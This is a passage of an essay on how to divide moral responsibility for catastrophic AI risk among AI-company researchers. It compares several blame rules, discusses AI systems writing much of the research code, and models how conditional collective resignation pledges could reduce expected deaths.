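| A fifth of them, as a guess at the number of researchers | 5,252 | about 152,000 |
| Anthropic's staff, if each company first takes a third of the total | 5,567 | about 47,900 |
| OpenAI's staff, on the same basis | 10,473 | about 25,500 |
| A billion users | 1,000,000,000 | 0.8 |

Splitting the total by company gives someone at Anthropic almost twice the share of someone at OpenAI, because Anthropic has hired fewer people. Counting people who work against the danger as contributors to AI's development is equally strange, because an AI company's staff would become less responsible whenever another critic starts doing that work. One signer, Mathieu Lariviere of Meta, wrote that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work full-time on reducing the risks of AI. If 5,000 of them work outside the three companies and we count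 them, the share of each person inside falls from 30,500 to 25,600.

### When AI systems do the research

Software is now one of the contributors. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. Alex Cloud, a researcher there, wrote in his comment on the letter that a year earlier he had written his own code and asked Claude for suggestions. Now he gives Claude general instructions, and it runs experiments to test his ideas much faster than he could.

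Writing 80% of the code isn't the same as doing 80% of the research, since people still choose many of the questions and judge the results. But suppose that software did come to do four-fifths of the work in the running case, with the total risk unchanged. Its part would account for 640 million expected victims and the direct human part for 160 million, or 16,000 for each of the 10,000 researchers. What happens to the 640 million depends on how we treat the software:

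- If it counts as a contributor in its own right, every human share falls from 80,000 to 16,000. Four-fifths of the harm then belongs to systems that few people would think of blaming, which creates a very large responsibility gap.
- If it counts as a tool and everyone directs an equal amount of it, each researcher's share stays at 80,000.
- If it counts as a tool and 500 people direct all of it, each of them has a further 1.28 million, for a total of about 1.3 million. The other 9,500 have 16,000 each.

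The last option seems the most reasonable when a few people actually give the instructions. An arsonist who uses a timer is no less responsible for the fire. Someone who sets a thousand copies of Claude to work on a dangerous project has chosen what all of them do, and her share of the responsibility should reflect that.

Her effect on the outcome is less clear. Each decision she makes now has larger consequences, but she may also be easier to replace, because a colleague could give the same model similar instructions. Her effect would be larger than before if her ideas were unusual, and smaller if she mainly carried out other people's ideas.

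Coxon expects most people's technical contributions to stop mattering soon. In November, he told Stanford University students that they had about a year to contribute at the leading companies before AI took over its own improvement. "After that, it's all politics for all of us," he said (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If he is right, a researcher will soon be able to say truthfully that her work is unneeded. That wouldn't excuse the work she did while it was still needed, including any that helped AI replace her.

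### Condemning the whole industry

The case for condemning everyone who builds advanced AI begins with the fact that some of them say it could cause a catastrophe. Soares remarks that if experts disagreed in the same way about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. The people at risk from AI haven't agreed to it, and most of those imposing the risk are skilled enough to find other work. If Carlsmith is right that the only possible justification is that someone else would do it anyway, the builders are relying on an excuse that most people would reject from a hired killer.

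This argument is strongest against people who know about the danger, make it worse and could easily leave. It is much weaker against a recruiter who has never thought about extinction, or a safety researcher who has good evidence that her work helps. Anyone making the argument also has to show that the excuse is false in the particular case, because a researcher who really does keep out someone more reckless saves lives by staying, whereas the hired killer could hardly claim to make his victims safer.

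Even where the argument succeeds, it shows that people are acting wrongly, and it doesn't follow that they are bad people. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, wrote under his own name that he worries his company is making a catastrophe much more likely. Perhaps he should resign. But someone who is indifferent to the danger wouldn't usually warn the public about his own employer. People can also misjudge their own usefulness because nearly everyone they know works in the same industry, and this is a more ordinary failing than not caring whether others die. (The reverse is possible too, since someone who cares only about money may do excellent safety work.)

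Separating the person from the act softens the criticism, but it doesn't make the act less dangerous, and it protects some people from blame better than others. If Marks is right that senior employees are the most worried, the people with the most power also have the least claim to ignorance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In an essay published the day before, he had written that pacing AI development did not mean halting the training of models. As paddo observes, Coxon had said that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, so the two men agree about the danger but not the remedy. Amodei may be doing the best he can if he is right that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front, but if he is wrong, he has less excuse than almost anyone who works for him.

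### The rules side by side

The table shows what each rule implies for one researcher in the running case, and the fact that would change the answer most.

| Rule | Result for one of the 10,000 | What would change it most |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the total | 80,000 expected victims | Who counts as a contributor |
| Shapley value | 80,000 expected victims | How the contributors are grouped |
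| Difference made | 80,000 if each adds the same risk, 0 if her work is surplus | Whether someone would replace her |
| Expected harm with an unknown threshold | 80,000 if every threshold from 1 to 10,000 is equally likely | How far past the threshold the field is likely to be |
| Buffon's rule for small chances | She may ignore her 1 in 100,000 | Where the cut-off lies |
| Bringing the outcome forward | The equivalent of 40,000 deaths if she hastens it by 17.5 hours | How soon a replacement would start |
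| Parfit's later view of overdetermined harm | Wrong if she had reason to think her work might matter | Her evidence that it was unneeded |
| Necessary element of a sufficient set | She is a cause | Whether she actually took part |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1/4,001 if the danger needs 6,000 people | The number of surplus colleagues |
| Friedenberg and Halpern's division of group blame | 0.000006 if coordinating would have cut the risk to 2% | How much coordinating would have cost |
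| Kutz's Complicity Principle | Accountable for the whole harm | Whether rival companies share a project |
| Nefsky's account of helping | A reason to stay out while the outcome is open | Whether the catastrophe is already certain |
| Budolfson's discounted footprint | 72,000 if the harm is 90% essential | Whether the same product could be made safely |
| Correlated choice | Leaving averts between 80,000 and 800 million if each adds the same risk | How many others would decide as she does |
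| Zimmerman's undivided blame | As much blame as if she had acted alone | What she knew, and what refusing would have cost her |

Several rules give the same figure, 80,000, only because the case is so symmetrical. For the infrastructure engineers, an equal share would still be 80,000, while the difference each makes is 160,000. If an equally dangerous applicant is certain to replace a researcher at once, the difference the researcher makes falls to zero, but her equal share and her degree of blame on Zimmerman's view stay the same.

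Many of the facts in the last column are also hard to find out. Nobody knows how far the field is from a threshold, and a researcher can only guess whether her successor would be more careful. She is in a much better position to know what she believed when she took the job and what she would lose by leaving. She can also help change some of the facts, such as how many others would leave with her.

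### Refusing together

When Coxon resigned, Anthropic lost one pretraining researcher out of more than 5,000 employees. On the running case's figures, if there was a 99% chance that someone equally dangerous would replace him, the loss of his labour averted about 800 expected deaths. The publicity may have mattered more. His first post had 169 million views within five days, and if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, it saved 8,000 lives in expectation.

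According to paddo, Coxon's post spread so widely because senior colleagues confirmed what he said. Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma gave similar warnings, but paddo reports that Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 reached about 6 million people and Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. Despite his post's reach, Coxon said in November that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind".

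A joint refusal would work differently, because replacements can run out. Suppose again that each of the 10,000 researchers adds the same amount of risk and that 500 people are waiting to take their places. By Trask's count, about 4% of the three companies' staff had signed the letter. If 4% of the researchers left, the companies could replace all 400, and no expected deaths would be averted. At Anthropic, the proportion who had signed was 9.8%. If 10% of the researchers left, 500 of the 1,000 posts would stay empty, and the departures would avert 40 million expected deaths.

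Signing a letter is much easier than giving up a job, however, and nobody wants to resign only to find that too few others have. One way round this is a conditional pledge, in which each researcher promises to leave if 4,000 people sign. Below that number, everyone keeps her post. Once the pledge has 4,000 signatures, they all leave, 3,500 posts stay empty, and the expected number of deaths falls by

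3,500 × 80,000 = 280 million.

If a researcher thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that her signature will be the one that completes the number, signing averts 2,800 deaths in expectation. Resigning alone averts none, since one of the 500 would take her place. And the pledge costs her almost nothing unless it succeeds. (It does depend on people keeping their word once the number is reached, which an organiser would have to take seriously.)

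People will sign only if they have some idea what the others think, so open letters can be useful even when they demand little. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Employees of Google and OpenAI made the same point in their letter about military AI. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

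According to Grayson, Coxon said at Stanford that AI companies talk about slowing down only to appease their employees and prevent a "mass exodus". If Coxon is right, a credible threat to leave could change a company's policy before anyone leaves.

If people at one company refused to take part, its rivals could still continue, and if people at every American company refused, China could. Whether an agreement could hold depends on what the companies want. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each would prefer to race even if it knew that the others had stopped. But if their leaders fear extinction as much as they say, the companies may be more like Ruth and Omar, who want the same outcome and need only to be confident of each other's choice. In September, state lawmakers called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (New York State Assembly, 2026). Coxon would go further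 and have an international body monitor computer chips so that no more than 5% of their computing power goes to training new models.

The employees' power to avert deaths by resigning may not last, because it depends on the companies needing them. Suppose AI systems and the outsiders together could fill 3,000 of the vacancies instead of 500. The same 4,000 resignations would then leave 1,000 posts empty and avert 80 million expected deaths instead of 280 million. If AI systems could fill all 4,000, the resignations would avert no deaths.
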